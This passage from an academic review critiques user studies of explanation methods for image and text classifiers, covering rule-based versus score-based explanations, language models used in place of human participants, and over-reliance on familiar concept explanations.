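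The study compares rules with scores. EAC and the lifted methods all used objects that SAM had outlined, and nobody saw a rule or a score based on superpixels. The results therefore support adding rules to concept-based explanations, but they aren't evidence that concepts are easier to use than superpixels. The researchers already had both kinds of rule from their automatic tests, so a questionnaire comparing Anchors on superpixels with Anchors on concepts would have taken little extra work.

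The wording of the questions also favoured the rules. The Anchors explanation stated that the model would classify the image as a space shuttle if the highlighted area remained. The question was whether the model would give the next image the same label, so the student only had to check whether the area was still there. The EAC instructions explained that a positive score supports the label and that a larger score means a stronger influence, but not how much of the total score a picture could lose before the label changed. This is a weakness of scores as a guide to labels, but stating a threshold might have reduced it.

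Students wrote "N" both when they expected the answer to be no and when the explanation didn't allow them to decide. This means that measuring precision favors rules. Suppose the rule for the truck photograph is that the truck and the house together guarantee "pickup", and a student sees the truck alone. The rule doesn't apply, so the student writes "N", which can't lower the precision. If the explanation gives scores instead, and the truck's is by far the highest, the student may well write "Y" and be wrong. The published figures don't include the share of all answers that were right, which would also count changes the students missed.

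Precision in the questionnaire also doesn't measure how accurate the rules are. In Liu and colleagues' automatic tests with YOLOv8 on Caltech-101, lifted Anchors had a precision of 96.7% and lifted LORE 82.1%. The students' results on ImageNet pictures reversed that order, with 72.0% for lifted Anchors and 97.0% for lifted LORE. The choice of changed pictures probably explains some of this. With so many possible labels, "a different label" is usually a safe answer once the main object has disappeared. Students may also have thought that a highlighted area remained when part of it had changed.

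The questionnaire had no group without explanations, so it shows how the rules and the scores compare, but not how much either helped people beyond common sense. Even without LORE, someone who sees a space shuttle removed from a photograph will expect the label to change.

The screening reduced this problem by excluding people who answered from their own expectations, but it also limits the results to readers who follow the explanation. Ordinary users may ignore an explanation that looks wrong to them, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many candidates did so in the screening test.

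### Language models in place of participants

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers have another model predict the explained model's outputs instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a version of this for explanations based on parts of the input text. The researchers train an "agent" model on texts with the explanations inserted and measure how much better it then predicts those outputs. They justify using a model in place of people by citing earlier findings that such scores correlate with people's ratings of how useful an explanation is.

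The substitute may not need the explanation, however. A capable language model can judge whether a film review is positive without it. If the classifier is usually right, the two will usually agree, whatever the explanation contains. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that language models can bypass explanations in this way. Its experiments cover six text datasets and seven sources of concepts, including one that uses the class names as concepts. One prompt tells the language model that its goal is to reproduce the classifier's output, to counter its tendency to give the correct answer instead.

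People have the same tendency, as shown by their 80.8% accuracy on beer reviews without explanations. The classifier's mistakes are the most informative cases, because common sense then leads people to the wrong prediction. Sun and colleagues chose samples on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time, so each set of twenty texts contained only two to four mistakes. An explanation that helped people only with the correct outputs could still score 80% or more.

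### When a familiar concept is wrong

Most people would expect a film-review classifier to use a concept such as "the acting is convincing", so they may believe an explanation that names it, even if the explanation is wrong. Grobrügge and colleagues mention confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks, as a weakness of explanations of single predictions in general. They suggest concepts as part of the remedy, but a concept that matches a reader's expectations could make the bias worse.

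*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) provides the most relevant measurements. It tested concept bottleneck models, which work like TBM, with experts and lay people, and let some participants intervene by correcting a concept. Experts who couldn't intervene agreed with the model's prediction on 81% of samples, but the model was right on only about 70%, so they must have accepted wrong predictions on at least 11% of samples, more than a third of the model's mistakes. Experts who could intervene agreed with the model's first prediction 66% of the time, slightly less often than it was right, and were more accurate overall.

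Correcting concepts seems to have made the experts more careful, because they had to check whether the model had judged a concept correctly before they could change it. The effect on lay people is less clear. Those who saw concept explanations alone followed the model more often and did the task better. Interventions raised agreement with the model in every lay group. The researchers warn that this could lead to too much trust, and suggest that lay people may follow the model when they are unsure.

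These results show that people can rely too much on a model whose predictions are explained with concepts. They don't show that the familiar wording was responsible, because experts may also follow a model that shows only a label. The results also don't transfer directly to UnCLE, whose users can't correct a concept inside the black box. The closest equivalent would be to let users edit the film review or the photograph and see how the output changes.

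People also tend to accept a reasonable description of a concept. Sun and colleagues asked 42 people to rate how much they agreed with the summaries that GPT-4o had written for ECO-Concept's concepts. Average agreement ranged from 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 across the seven datasets. The researchers conclude that the summaries were good, which may be true, but raters saw each summary beside three texts that strongly activated the concept, and many descriptions could fit three texts. Mixing in summaries written for other concepts would have shown how readily people agree with a wrong one.

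A direct test would vary an explanation's correctness without changing its appearance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this with heat maps on time-series plots (graphs of a quantity over time). Each participant sees maps that overlap with the decisive part of the plot by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants first learn to predict the AI's label with feedback after every answer, then make predictions without feedback.

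The same design would also work for concepts. For a film-review classifier known to respond mainly to remarks about the plot, one group could see an accurate explanation that gives a high score to "the plot is gripping", and another could see a false one that gives the same score to "the acting is convincing". A third group could see a false explanation made of single words. All three groups would then predict the classifier's output for reviews that praise only the plot or only the acting. If the false concept misled people more often than the false words did, and they were just as confident, the concept's familiar wording would be a likely cause.
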